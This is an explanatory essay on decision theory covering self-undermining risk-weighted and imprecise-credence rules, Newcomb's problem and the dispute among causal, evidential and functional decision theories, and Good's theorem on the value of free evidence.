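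The 2023 draft shows what the agent would prefer. Pettigrew calculated the following ranges for an agent who has credence 0.3 in the first state and thinks every combination of utilities equally likely.

| Power in her risk function | Powers she would rather use |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Between 0.5 and 1.1 |
| 0.7 | Between 0.7 and 1.03 |
| 1 (expected utility) | None |
| 1.5 | Between 1.05 and 1.5 |
| 2 | Between 1.2 and 2 |

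Every agent in the table except the expected utility maximizer would prefer a less extreme attitude to risk, but only the risk-seeking agents would prefer expected utility theory itself. A risk-averse agent with a power of 2 would like her proxy to be a little bolder than she is, but not to ignore risk altogether. So she can't take her theory's failure as a reason to switch straight to expected utility theory. For a bet at an unknown price, Pettigrew even found several price distributions for which she would choose a more cautious proxy, with a power of 2.1.

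These calculations make it hard to dismiss the problem as a trick. They cover only small decision problems and a few families of risk functions, so they are not a general proof. No result could cover every possible expectation about future decision problems, because an agent who is certain which one she will face always approves of a proxy who chooses as she would.

### When credences are not exact

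Every agent so far has had an exact credence in each state. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which this requirement seems too demanding. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball. A credence of 1/3 in red is reasonable, but the evidence is compatible with any credence in black from 0 to 2/3. Some philosophers would represent a person's beliefs here with a *credal set*, which contains all the probability functions she hasn't ruled out.

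Pettigrew and colleagues use two choices based on Ellsberg's:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

People tend to prefer bets whose chances they know, so they often choose 1E over 1F and 2F over 2E. A rule called *Γ-Maximin* (gamma-maximin) requires both choices. It tells the agent to calculate each option's expected utility by every function in her credal set, then pick the option whose lowest figure is highest. If each pound counts as one unit of utility, 1E has an expected utility of 3.33 by every function, while 1F's can be as low as 1. Similarly, 2F has an expected utility of 6.67 by every function, while 2E's can be as low as 4.33.

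Now suppose she thinks her proxy is equally likely to face either choice. If she tells the proxy to pick 1E in the first choice and 2F in the second, she can expect £5 whichever ball comes out. For a red ball, for instance, she has equal chances of getting £10 from 1E and nothing from 2F. If she tells the proxy to pick 1F and 2E instead, she can expect £6 whichever ball comes out, so the unknown proportions no longer matter. Γ-Maximin therefore forbids the first strategy, which is the only one that conforms to it, and this makes it strongly self-undermining.

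Two popular alternatives are more permissive. *E-Admissibility* permits an option if it has the highest expected utility, or ties for highest, under at least one function in the credal set. *Maximality* forbids an option only if some single alternative has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Both permit all four bets, since a low enough credence in black favours 1E and 2E, and a high enough one favours 1F and 2F. So every strategy fits both rules.

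But the rules don't permit every strategy. If the agent thinks she might face either choice, E-Admissibility forbids the combination of 1E and 2F. 1E is the better bet only if the credence in black is at most 7/30, and 2F only if it is at least 13/30, so no single function supports both. Maximality also forbids this combination when the two choices are equally likely, because on every function its expected payoff is £5, compared with £6 for 1F and 2E. If the agent were only 10 per cent confident of facing the first choice, Maximality wouldn't forbid any combination.

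Each rule always permits some strategies that conform to it, provided the agent's credences about the urn and about the choices she will face are suitably related, so neither rule is strongly self-undermining. If she treats the two matters as independent, E-Admissibility permits only strategies that she is certain will match expected utility theory with one function from her set. Maximality gives the same result if she also has exact credences about which problems she will face, and these are spread widely enough that ties in expected utility have no chance of arising.

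Followers of these rules often have to choose one function and stick to it across all the problems they might face, instead of tossing a coin whenever a rule leaves several options open. In the urn case, tossing a coin in either choice gives an expected £5.50 whichever ball comes out, while choosing 1F and 2E gives £6.

This verdict is milder than the one in Pettigrew's 2023 draft. Pettigrew had tested six rules for imprecise credences, and the only one that passed was to take the midpoint of one's range and maximize expected utility with it. E-Admissibility and Maximality both failed. Pettigrew assumed that when a rule permitted both options, the agent's choice between them didn't depend on the problem she faced or the state of the world, which is much like picking at random. The 2025 paper still criticizes picking at random, but it also considers each strategy separately and finds that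 some pass.

It is less clear whether these rules remain real alternatives to expected utility theory. A person who picks one function from her credal set and always acts on it behaves exactly like an expected utility maximizer with those credences. Her attitude to the options may still differ, because she can regard 1E and 1F as incomparable, so that adding a penny to one wouldn't make her prefer it. No one with exact credences would regard them that way. But it is odd to insist that she coordinate her choices across two problems when she will face only one of them.

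### Is it a fault?

Pettigrew and colleagues give two arguments against strongly self-undermining theories. In the first, they suppose that such a theory is correct, so whatever it forbids is irrational. The theory forbids every strategy that fits it, so choosing as the correct theory requires would be irrational, which they consider absurd. The time and effort needed to follow the theory can't explain this result, because the theory forbids those strategies even to someone who can follow them perfectly without spending any time or effort.

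However, planning to pick Risky and picking Risky are different acts, and the investor performs them with different information. A theory can imply that the plan is irrational and the later choice rational without contradicting itself. A contradiction requires the further principle that a rational plan can't consist of irrational choices, at least if the agent learns nothing in the meantime that bears on their results. This is attractive, but a defender of the Allais preferences has already rejected Independence and may be willing to reject this principle too.

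The second argument is that the theory's recommendations conflict. According to the investor's theory, she should pick Risky when the choice comes up, but she should also have arranged beforehand to pick Safe. People sometimes have good reason to restrict their future choices. Ulysses had his sailors bind him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would change what he wanted or how well he reasoned. The investor has no such reason, because her desires and her opinion of the company stay the same and she reasons perfectly throughout.

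She could resolve the conflict by making a plan and sticking to it. In his lecture, Pettigrew lists this strategy, called *resolute choice*, among the standard defences of theories that depart from expected utility. A resolute investor who planned on Safe picks Safe, even though she would now prefer Risky. But her plan depended on what she would have received if the choice hadn't come up. She planned on Safe because she would have received £1m, and would have planned on Risky if she would have received nothing. So two resolute investors with the same credences, utilities and attitude to risk could face the same two investments and choose differently because of prizes neither can now receive.

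Another defence is that the theory was never meant for choices between strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that its supporters present it as a theory of all decisions. It would also be difficult to separate choices between strategies from other choices. Instructing a broker is an ordinary financial decision, and the instructions in the Allais case have exactly the same probabilities and payoffs as a pair of lottery tickets. A defender would have to explain why the theory applies to the tickets but not to the instructions.

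A more interesting reply is to change how the agent updates her credences. The investor's choices would match her instructions if she became less confident in the company on learning that the choice had come up. With the utilities and risk function above, her credence that the company will survive would have to fall from about 0.91 to below 0.71. Defenders of Buchak's theory have some reason to consider this, since several standard arguments for conditionalization assume that rational people maximize expected utility. But by the investor's own account, the choice has nothing to do with the company's prospects, so she would be treating irrelevant news as evidence. Pettigrew and colleagues seem right to call this "a significant bullet to bite".

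In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak responded to earlier arguments by Pettigrew and the philosopher Rachael Briggs that only expected utility maximizers are rational. She held that the arguments fail, but granted that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

The charge of self-undermining is in one respect harder to escape than the familiar complaint that a theory leads its followers into sure losses. Pettigrew gives the example of an agent whose risk function is *r*(*x*) = *x*³. She can take a bet in which she gains 2 if a tennis player wins a match and loses 1 otherwise. If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the bet is worth −1 + (0.125 × 3) = −0.625 to her, so she declines. She also declines the reverse bet, on the player losing, although the two bets together would gain her 1 for certain.

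She can defend this choice, though it looks foolish. Suppose that when the first bet arrives, she thinks the second is equally likely to be the reverse bet or a repeat of the first. If she takes the first bet and then gets another like it, she can no longer protect herself. By her theory, declining everything is worth 0 and every other plan she could carry out is worth less. She can reasonably accept missing a sure gain now and then in order to follow a policy that suits her. The investor can't defend her choice of Risky in this way, because she has already weighed the good cases against the bad by her own standards, and her policy came out worse. It also doesn't help her to treat a person at two times as two people, since the broker faces only one decision.

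### What passing shows

Maximin, the rule the second patient follows, ranks options by their worst outcomes. In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew shows that it passes the test. Maximin ranks strategies by the lowest utility they could lead to in any problem and any state. Suppose a rival strategy had a higher lowest utility than Maximin. Take a problem in which Maximin's pick could lead to Maximin's lowest utility. Every possible outcome of the rival's pick in that problem would be better than that. The rival's pick would then have a better worst outcome than Maximin's pick, which is impossible, since Maximin always picks the option whose worst outcome is best.

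Passing this test is a poor reason to trust Maximin. *Self-recommending decision theories* points out that the rule favours £1 for certain over a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of £10 trillion and a 1 per cent chance of 99p. Maximin can also pass for a trivial reason. If the agent might face a problem in which every option could lead to the lowest possible utility, then every strategy has the same worst case, and Maximin permits them all. The second patient would then approve of a delegate who followed Maximin, but equally of one who always picked the option with the worst possible outcome. A theory that permits every option passes for much the same reason.

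Expected utility theory is much stricter about whom its followers may trust. If they think a bet could be offered at any price, they can delegate only to someone who maximizes expected utility with the same credence. This holds whatever their credence is. The patient who is 0.4 confident of Illness 1 would want a delegate who picks Medicine 2, while the doctor who is 0.7 confident of it would want one who picks Medicine 1. Both follow a theory that passes the test, but at most one will pick the medicine that works better.

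## What if the world responds to the procedure and not only to the act?

The proof that using expected utility theory is justified by the theory's own standard assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent picks. This is reasonable for a patient choosing a medicine, because she has the same illness whichever rule she follows. But other people often respond to the way someone decides. A lender turns away a borrower who seems likely to default, and a blackmailer has little reason to threaten someone with a reputation for never paying. An agent's way of deciding can therefore affect which options she has, as well as which one she chooses.

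### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already guessed what she will do. He put $1m in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Suppose that he is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, and that she cares only about the money.

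| | $1m in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box ("one-boxing") | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes ("two-boxing") | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT recommends one-boxing because it is strong evidence that the box is full. The expected payoff of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1m = $990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence that the box is empty, so its expected payoff is (0.99 × $1,000) + (0.01 × $1,001,000) = $11,000. EDT would still recommend one-boxing if the predictor were right only 51 per cent of the time.

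CDT ranks acts only by their effects, and neither choice can change what is already in the box. If *p* is the agent's credence that the million is there, she expects *p* × $1m from taking the opaque box alone and $1,000 more from taking both, so two-boxing has the higher expected payoff whatever *p* is.

Now suppose the agent hears about the game a day before the predictor studies her, and can decide then whether to become a one-boxer or a two-boxer. This decision does affect what he puts in the box, so the expected payoffs are the same under CDT as under EDT: $990,000 if she becomes a one-boxer and $11,000 if she becomes a two-boxer. CDT therefore recommends becoming a one-boxer. But if she still follows CDT when the boxes arrive, it recommends taking both.

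Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls a way of deciding *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. An agent that can rewrite its own code could act on this wish by adding an exception for Newcomb's problem. A person who regrets being a two-boxer but cannot change is reflectively inconsistent too.

CDT doesn't advise a change whenever a choice would be bad news. Yudkowsky describes a gene that makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses:

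| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| No gene | 8% die | 11% die |

If 95 per cent of chewers have the gene and only 5 per cent of other people do, about 85 per cent of chewers die, compared with about 15 per cent of the others. So chewing is strong evidence that a person will die, even though it lowers the risk for everyone who does it. A follower of CDT chews, and she has no reason to commit in advance to abstaining, since no commitment can change her genes. On a simple reading of EDT, an agent should abstain. Some philosophers reply that the agent can already tell from her craving for gum whether she probably has the gene, so chewing gives her no further evidence that she has it.

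### Son of CDT

CDT recommends adopting a rule that one-boxes only when the rule can still affect the prediction. Suppose an agent adopts a new decision rule at 7 a.m. and plays against two predictors at noon. They are equally accurate and offer the same sums, but one studied her at 6 a.m. and the other will study her at 8 a.m. Her new rule can affect only the later prediction, so CDT recommends a rule that takes one box from the 8 a.m. predictor and both boxes from the 6 a.m. predictor. *Son of CDT*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives that name to the successor that a CDT agent would write if it expected the successor to face Newcomb's problem.

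The time that matters is when the predictor gathers his information, not when he fills the box. If he studied the agent at 6 a.m. and filled the box at 11, her new rule would still come too late to affect his prediction. A good enough predictor could also foresee at 6 a.m. that she was about to adopt a rule under which she would take both his boxes. She can therefore expect $11,000 from him and $990,000 from the other predictor, although the two games look identical at noon.

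More reflection doesn't remove the difference. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), argues that this combination of rules is stable. If a follower of CDT asks at 7 a.m. whether to take account of the earlier prediction as well, she will conclude that doing so can't benefit her, because that prediction has already been made. He was responding to Gary Drescher's proposal that an agent should keep reconsidering which facts to take into account until its answer stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that the agent needs a theory to start with, and different starting theories may lead to different stopping points, or to a cycle that never stops. An agent who no longer wants to change her rule may just have reached the one that her original theory led to.

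### EDT has the same problem with different timing

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. Taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if she sees the million, and $1,000 instead of nothing if she sees that the large box is empty. She already knows what is in the boxes, so her choice gives her no new evidence about it, and EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the large box empty.

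Before looking, a follower of EDT would like to commit to taking one box. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, she expects $990,000 with the commitment and $11,000 without it. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided the predictor could foresee the purchase.

A follower of CDT wants to commit herself before the predictor studies her, while a follower of EDT wants to do so before she sees what he did. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) illustrates the difference with a prediction made before the agent was born. According to CDT, she has nothing to gain from committing, but EDT still recommends it because it would be good news about what the predictor did.

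Yudkowsky gives a case in which EDT is inconsistent and no one predicts anything. Researchers give each volunteer one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it receives $1m later. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns the drinker nothing. The volunteers then choose an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla receive $1,000. Ninety per cent of those who choose each flavour drank the matching soda.

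After drinking her soda, a follower of EDT expects $900,000 if she chooses chocolate and $101,000 if she chooses vanilla, so she chooses chocolate. If she could commit to a flavor before the researchers handed out the sodas, her commitment would not be evidence about which soda she would get. She would then expect $500,000 with chocolate and $501,000 with vanilla, so she would commit to vanilla. Her choice of ice cream never affects whether she gets the million, so she loses $1,000 by choosing chocolate.

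### Is it the agent's fault that she can't bind herself?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem. He called such a series a *world*. A decision rule might recommend itself for some worlds and a conflicting rule for others.

Meacham developed this idea into a test much like the one that Pettigrew and his colleagues later used. He doesn't count every failure against a theory. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget this before she can bet, would do better to follow a rule that always bets on heads, but the fault lies in her memory. He also excludes agents who expect their values to change or expect to break their own rule.

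EDT still fails because of the transparent boxes. CDT fails in a case called Satan's Apple, by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. One extra piece can never turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so whatever else she does, she is better off taking the piece in front of her. She therefore takes every piece and ends up at −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused them all, and almost 1 if she had stopped after a hundred.

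Pettigrew's test wouldn't have detected this problem. In that test, the agent was uncertain which single decision she would face, whereas Eve faces a series of decisions whose consequences depend on one another.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne attribute Eve's expulsion to a lack of self-control, not a lack of rationality, because CDT would permit her to bind herself to stopping after a hundred pieces if she could. Meacham calls the general version of this defence of decision theory the *Binding Principle*, which says that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. This principle would also excuse EDT's failure with the transparent boxes.

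Meacham rejects this excuse. A person who can bind herself has an additional option, so she faces a different decision problem, and good advice about that problem doesn't make up for bad advice about the original one. Omniscience would be useful too, but a theory that gave terrible advice to everyone who lacked it would still be a bad theory. He does accept that a theory isn't at fault if no other rule could avoid the bad result without binding. This more modest excuse doesn't help CDT or EDT, because other rules can avoid the bad result without it.

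### Theories that aim to need no rewriting

Meacham's own example is *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able. She begins with her initial credences, which one can interpret as those she ought to have with no evidence at all. She uses them to evaluate whole strategies. The value of a strategy is the sum, over all the ways the world might be, of

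[her initial credence that the world would be that way under the strategy] × [the utility of its being that way].

She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes in her present situation. She can do this without having made a plan or even heard of the problem before.

One can read the words "under the strategy" causally or evidentially, and both readings have problems. The evidential version recommends taking one box even when the agent can see that it is empty, which Meacham considers counterintuitive. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects that it also gives the wrong advice in medical cases like the one about gum. He objects to the causal version because the best strategy can depend on when the agent chooses it. If the prediction takes place at noon on 1 July 2017, she has to estimate whether she is choosing before or after that moment without using any of her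 evidence, including evidence about the date. With a nearly perfect predictor, a credence of 0.001 that the prediction is still to come would be enough to favour one-boxing, but it is hard to say what credence someone with no evidence should have.

Wolfgang Spohn tried to justify one-boxing from within causal decision theory. In his *reflexive decision theory*, the agent's model of her situation includes the causes of her action, namely her beliefs, desires and intentions. In Newcomb's problem, these can also cause the prediction. An agent who evaluates them together with their effects can have a causal reason to be in the state that leads to one-boxing. A two-boxer can reply that this state has already affected the predictor by the time the agent chooses. The dispute is then about whether the agent may treat her earlier state of mind as something she can still choose.

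Yudkowsky introduces *timeless decision theory* with an example about two calculators. Suppose a factory sets both to work out 123 × 456, then sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. An engineer who has inspected both machines but hasn't done the multiplication knows that the displays will match, but not what they will show. If she learns that the one on Venus shows 56,088, she can infer that the one on Mars does too, even though neither affects the other and she already knew the physical state of both. Yudkowsky argues that a causal diagram must therefore include the result of the calculation, with arrows from it to both displays.

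An agent's choice can also be the result of a calculation, and an accurate predictor has to reproduce that calculation in some form. Under timeless decision theory, she chooses as though she were determining the calculation's result everywhere it is carried out. She ranks each option by adding up the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that it would occur if her calculation selected that option. If it selected one-boxing, the predictor would have expected this and filled the box, so she takes one box. The result of her calculation does not affect her genes, so she chews gum.

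The theory also requires her to keep some agreements that she would break under CDT or EDT. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a man is dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her afterwards ($100 in Yudkowsky's version). A man who follows CDT or EDT would keep his money once he was safely in town, so the driver, foreseeing this, leaves him in the desert. A follower of timeless decision theory reasons that if he had decided not to pay, he would still be there. So he pays, even if he learned about the prediction only on arrival. A man who had adopted Son of CDT wouldn't pay if the driver had based her prediction on what he was like before he adopted it.

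Yudkowsky later developed the idea with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They say that agents should treat each decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that would be best for that function to give. They claim that functional decision theory (FDT) does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem, better than EDT in medical cases and better than both in the desert case.

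Schwarz reviewed their paper for a philosophy journal and set out his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). His most technical objection is about how the agent considers her options. The function's choice in a given problem is a mathematical fact, so she has to suppose a mathematical falsehood to evaluate any other option. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but there everything follows from a false supposition. If the function selects one box, supposing that it selects both would imply that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars, and even that it contains a round square. FDT needs a method that allows only the first of these implications, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they don't have one. Schwarz wonders why they don't have the agent suppose instead that she is the kind of person who would take both boxes, which may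 be false but isn't impossible.

He also thinks that FDT's recommendations are sometimes absurd. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone unless she pays him $1, and she is certain that nothing like this will happen again. Under FDT, refusing can be the right choice, because people who refuse are less likely to be threatened in the first place. As a reader of Schwarz's post pointed out, this depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who would pay. If ruin would cost her $100,000, refusing is the better policy only if he threatens refusers less than 1/100,000 as often as payers. But a blackmailer that accurate could still threaten a refuser by mistake, and under FDT she should then accept ruin to save $1.

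The philosopher William MacAskill gave an even starker example in a 2019 critique of FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right-hand box, and would have left the box empty if she had expected the agent to take the left. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times. FDT tells the agent to take the left-hand box. As a policy, this saves $100 almost every time and is fatal once in 10²⁴ times, so it is better for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶. But the boxes are open, so this agent can see that she is in the fatal case.

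Some defenders of FDT reply that an accurate prediction may involve simulating the agent, so she can't assume that she is the real person and not the simulation. Schwarz answered a similar argument about blackmail by saying that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. FDT's advice then depends on the value of the policy, which a follower of CDT considers irrelevant once she can see the bomb.

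### Can the right theory advise people not to use it?

Causal decision theorists can accept that one-boxers do better and still hold that two-boxing is rational. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Joyce imagines Rachel, who follows CDT and takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, a rich woman who leaves it. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the kind of person who leaves it. But she wishes only that she had Irene's options, and doesn't approve of Irene's choice. If Rachel had been in Irene's place, with the million already in the bank, she would have taken the $1,000 as well.

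Parfit defended the more general idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that everyone should believe a different theory, and argued that this doesn't prove the theory wrong. In one of his examples, a robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, although his behaviour afterwards is irrational. People discussing Newcomb's problem on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019 likewise separated the *criterion* of a rational act from the *procedure* an agent should use.

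A busy doctor who uses a shortcut also departs from expected utility theory in a way the theory justifies. But she does so because calculation takes time and effort, and if it took neither, she would lose nothing by following the theory. A one-boxer may already be able to calculate without effort, yet by CDT's standards it was rational for her to adopt a procedure that would select an act that is irrational by those same standards.

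Even if CDT recommends that an agent stop using it, it still matters at least while she is choosing her new procedure, because it affects which one she chooses. Son of CDT takes both boxes from the predictor who studied her at 6 a.m., while FDT takes one box from each predictor. CDT also applies directly to someone who hears about Newcomb's problem only after the predictor has finished, which is how philosophers usually present the problem.

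The charge is more convincing once the agent has changed. If her new procedure selects one box, the verdict that this is irrational is no use to her, because she adopted the procedure so that she wouldn't act on that verdict. Parfit's example makes the verdict look more normal than it is, because the drug has obviously damaged the man's thinking. The one-boxer may reason perfectly and know exactly why she is leaving the $1,000 behind. To count her choice as irrational, CDT has to separate the rationality of an act from the rationality of the plan it completes, even though she was thinking clearly when she made the plan and has learned nothing surprising since.

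The best argument for separating them relies on a principle that Schwarz states in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a discussion of a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The principle forbids an act whenever the agent knows that a particular alternative would leave her better off. One-boxing always violates it, because two-boxing would leave the agent exactly $1,000 better off. But Ahmed argues that whatever makes the principle attractive for single acts also makes it attractive for series of acts, where CDT appears to violate it. Eve, for example, takes every piece of the apple although she knows this will leave her worse off than taking none. A causal decision theorist therefore has to explain why a guaranteed loss matters so much more when it comes from one choice than from several.

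### Can results settle the dispute?

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper replied that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will get rich. Their reply is consistent, but as Meacham points out, it would only persuade someone who already thought one-boxing was irrational. Greene adds that the predictor rewards people he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, rather than irrationality as such.

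A better reply is that EDT's followers aren't always rich either. They do badly with transparent boxes, and Arntzenius described another case in which they do worse than followers of CDT. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she is going to win it. If she is going to win, betting on the Red Sox gets her $2 instead of $1, and if she is going to lose, it loses her $1 instead of $2. So a follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

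So results don't support EDT in general. They could still support some theory that does well in all these cases, but only if people can agree on how to interpret the results. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play Newcomb's game, and the predictor is right about exactly 99 per cent of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Box full | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
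| Box empty | 10 people get $0 | 990 people get $1,000 |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers are far richer on average, but two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers whose box had the same contents. Similarly, gum chewers die more often overall, but less often both among people with the gene and among people without it. Most people would ignore the averages in the gum case and chew. We can't tell from the table alone whether to ignore them in Newcomb's problem too.

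Greene proposes treating such cases as experiments. In an experiment, such as a drug trial, researchers decide what to vary and hold constant whatever it doesn't affect. If they vary the *act* in Newcomb's problem, they hold the contents of the box constant and find that taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000. If they vary the *decision theory* and let the predictor respond, they find that people who follow theories that recommend one box earn far more. In the gum case, varying either one leaves everyone's genes unchanged, so people should chew gum in both versions of the experiment. This explains why someone might reasonably treat the two correlations differently, taking one box but also chewing gum.

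Greene prefers to vary the theory. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all prevent people from getting what they want, and he thinks it would be odd if being rational could too. He calls theories built on this idea *success-first* decision theories. His tests exclude errors caused by false beliefs or limited computing power. They also exclude cases that reward people for using a particular theory, regardless of what it leads them to do. He examines several existing success-first theories and finds none entirely satisfactory.

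Greene's proposal makes the dispute clearer but doesn't end it. A two-boxer can accept the results of both experiments and still say that rationality is about acts. The results also depend on when the experimenters assign the theories. One-boxing theories win if the experimenters assign them before the predictor studies anyone, and two-boxing theories win if they wait until he has filled the boxes. Greene chooses the time when an agent could first adopt a theory. He therefore excludes predictions made before the agent's birth, since they test whatever produced the agent and not her own decision-making. FDT recommends one-boxing even when the prediction was made before her birth, so Greene's standard can't fully support it.

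Yudkowsky tries to identify fair tests in another way. He grants that no theory should have to do well in every conceivable world. If a superintelligence threatened to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences, a self-modifying expected utility maximizer would rewrite itself to choose alphabetically. This wouldn't show that alphabetical order is a rational basis for choice. He considers a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what kind of choice the agent makes or is predicted to make, and not on how the agent arrives at it. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. CDT does as well as any theory in a narrower class of problems, where the outcome depends only on acts the agent has actually performed.

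Schwarz objects that each side can define fairness to suit itself. A follower of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff depends partly on what is in the box, which she can't control. A follower of EDT will want to include every outcome that her choice is evidence about. Schwarz knows of no neutral definition under which FDT always does best. If the test is how well people do in their actual situation, CDT does better than FDT, because it tells a blackmail victim to pay $1 and avoid ruin. FDT may do better over a lifetime, since its followers may receive fewer threats.

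Even over a lifetime, changing what an agent cares about may improve its results more than changing its decision theory. Schwarz considers two identical prisoners who must separately decide whether to confess. If both confess, they each serve five years, and if both stay silent, they each serve one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But if she cares about the other prisoner's sentence as much as her own, silence is never worse for her and is much better if the other prisoner stays silent too. Similarly, a proud person who would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail can refuse to pay without giving up CDT. Schwarz would design an agent for a world like ours to follow CDT and care about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

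The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld makes the more general point that each theory has its own way of scoring performance. Scoring a rule requires saying what would happen if an agent used it, and the theories disagree about which consequences to count. Schwarz's question about which agent an engineer should build is more practical, but it has the same problem. Suppose a predictor studied the engineer last year and put $1m in a box if he expected her to build a one-boxer. If she follows CDT, she will build a two-boxer, because the box is already full or empty. If she follows EDT and hasn't looked inside, she will build a one-boxer, because doing so would be evidence that the box is full.

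## Can an ideal Bayesian agent discover that its starting beliefs are bad?

An agent with an excellent theory of choice can still do badly because of what it believes. The patient who took her credences from a horoscope may take the wrong medicine even though she maximizes expected utility correctly. An agent's *prior* is the set of credences it has before it sees some body of evidence. The ideal Bayesian agent revises its prior only by conditionalization, so only new evidence can correct a bad prior. Whether the prior gets corrected depends on which evidence the agent gets, and sometimes on whether the agent chooses to look for it.

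### The value of a free test

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal Bayesian agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms presents the proof and reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

The patient who is 0.4 confident of Illness 1 can use expected utility to decide whether to have the blood test. The test comes back positive for 90 per cent of people with Illness 1 and 30 per cent of people with Illness 2. The table divides each medicine's expected utility into the part from positive results and the part from negative results. For example, the part from positive results for Medicine 1 is (0.36 × 9) + (0.18 × 3) = 3.78.

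| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | **3.78** | 1.62 | 5.40 |
| Medicine 2 | 1.80 | **4.20** | 6.00 |

If she decides now, she must choose one row, and the better row adds up to 6. If she waits for the result, she can take the better figure in each column, for a total of 3.78 + 4.20 = 7.98. Choosing the best figure in every column never gives a lower total than choosing a single row. This proof works for any number of options and results. The totals are equal only if one option is best whatever the result.

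The patient with the horoscope is in that position. A negative test would lower her credence in Illness 1 only from 0.99 to 0.93, so she would take Medicine 1 either way and the test is worth nothing to her. Three negative results from independent tests would lower her credence to 0.22 and change her mind, but she thinks this so unlikely that she values the three tests at about 0.015 units. If she actually has Illness 2, the tests have a 34 per cent chance of switching her to the right medicine, which makes them worth 2.4 units. Her valuation is so much lower because, under the theorem, she calculates the value of evidence using her own bad prior.

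### Trusting one's later self

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim, because the proof relies on several assumptions. One is that gathering information doesn't change anything else that matters. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to make sure that it still works. The theorem also fails for agents who follow evidential decision theory, since they may pay not to look inside Newcomb's boxes.

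Another assumption is that the agent is sure she will respond to the evidence correctly. Skyrms imagines that the *Star Trek* villain Khan is about to put a worm in a prisoner's brain, which will make her conditionalize on the opposite of what she observes. If the first patient thought this would happen to her, she would expect to take Medicine 2 after a positive test and Medicine 1 after a negative one. Taking the test would then have an expected value of 1.80 + 1.62 = 3.42, so she should refuse it and take Medicine 2, which has an expected value of 6.

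The worm gives her a reason to distrust her later credences. According to the *reflection principle*, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, a rational agent has no such distrust. On the supposition that her later credence in a claim will be *x*, her present credence in it should also be *x*:

*P*(claim | my later credence in the claim is *x*) = *x*

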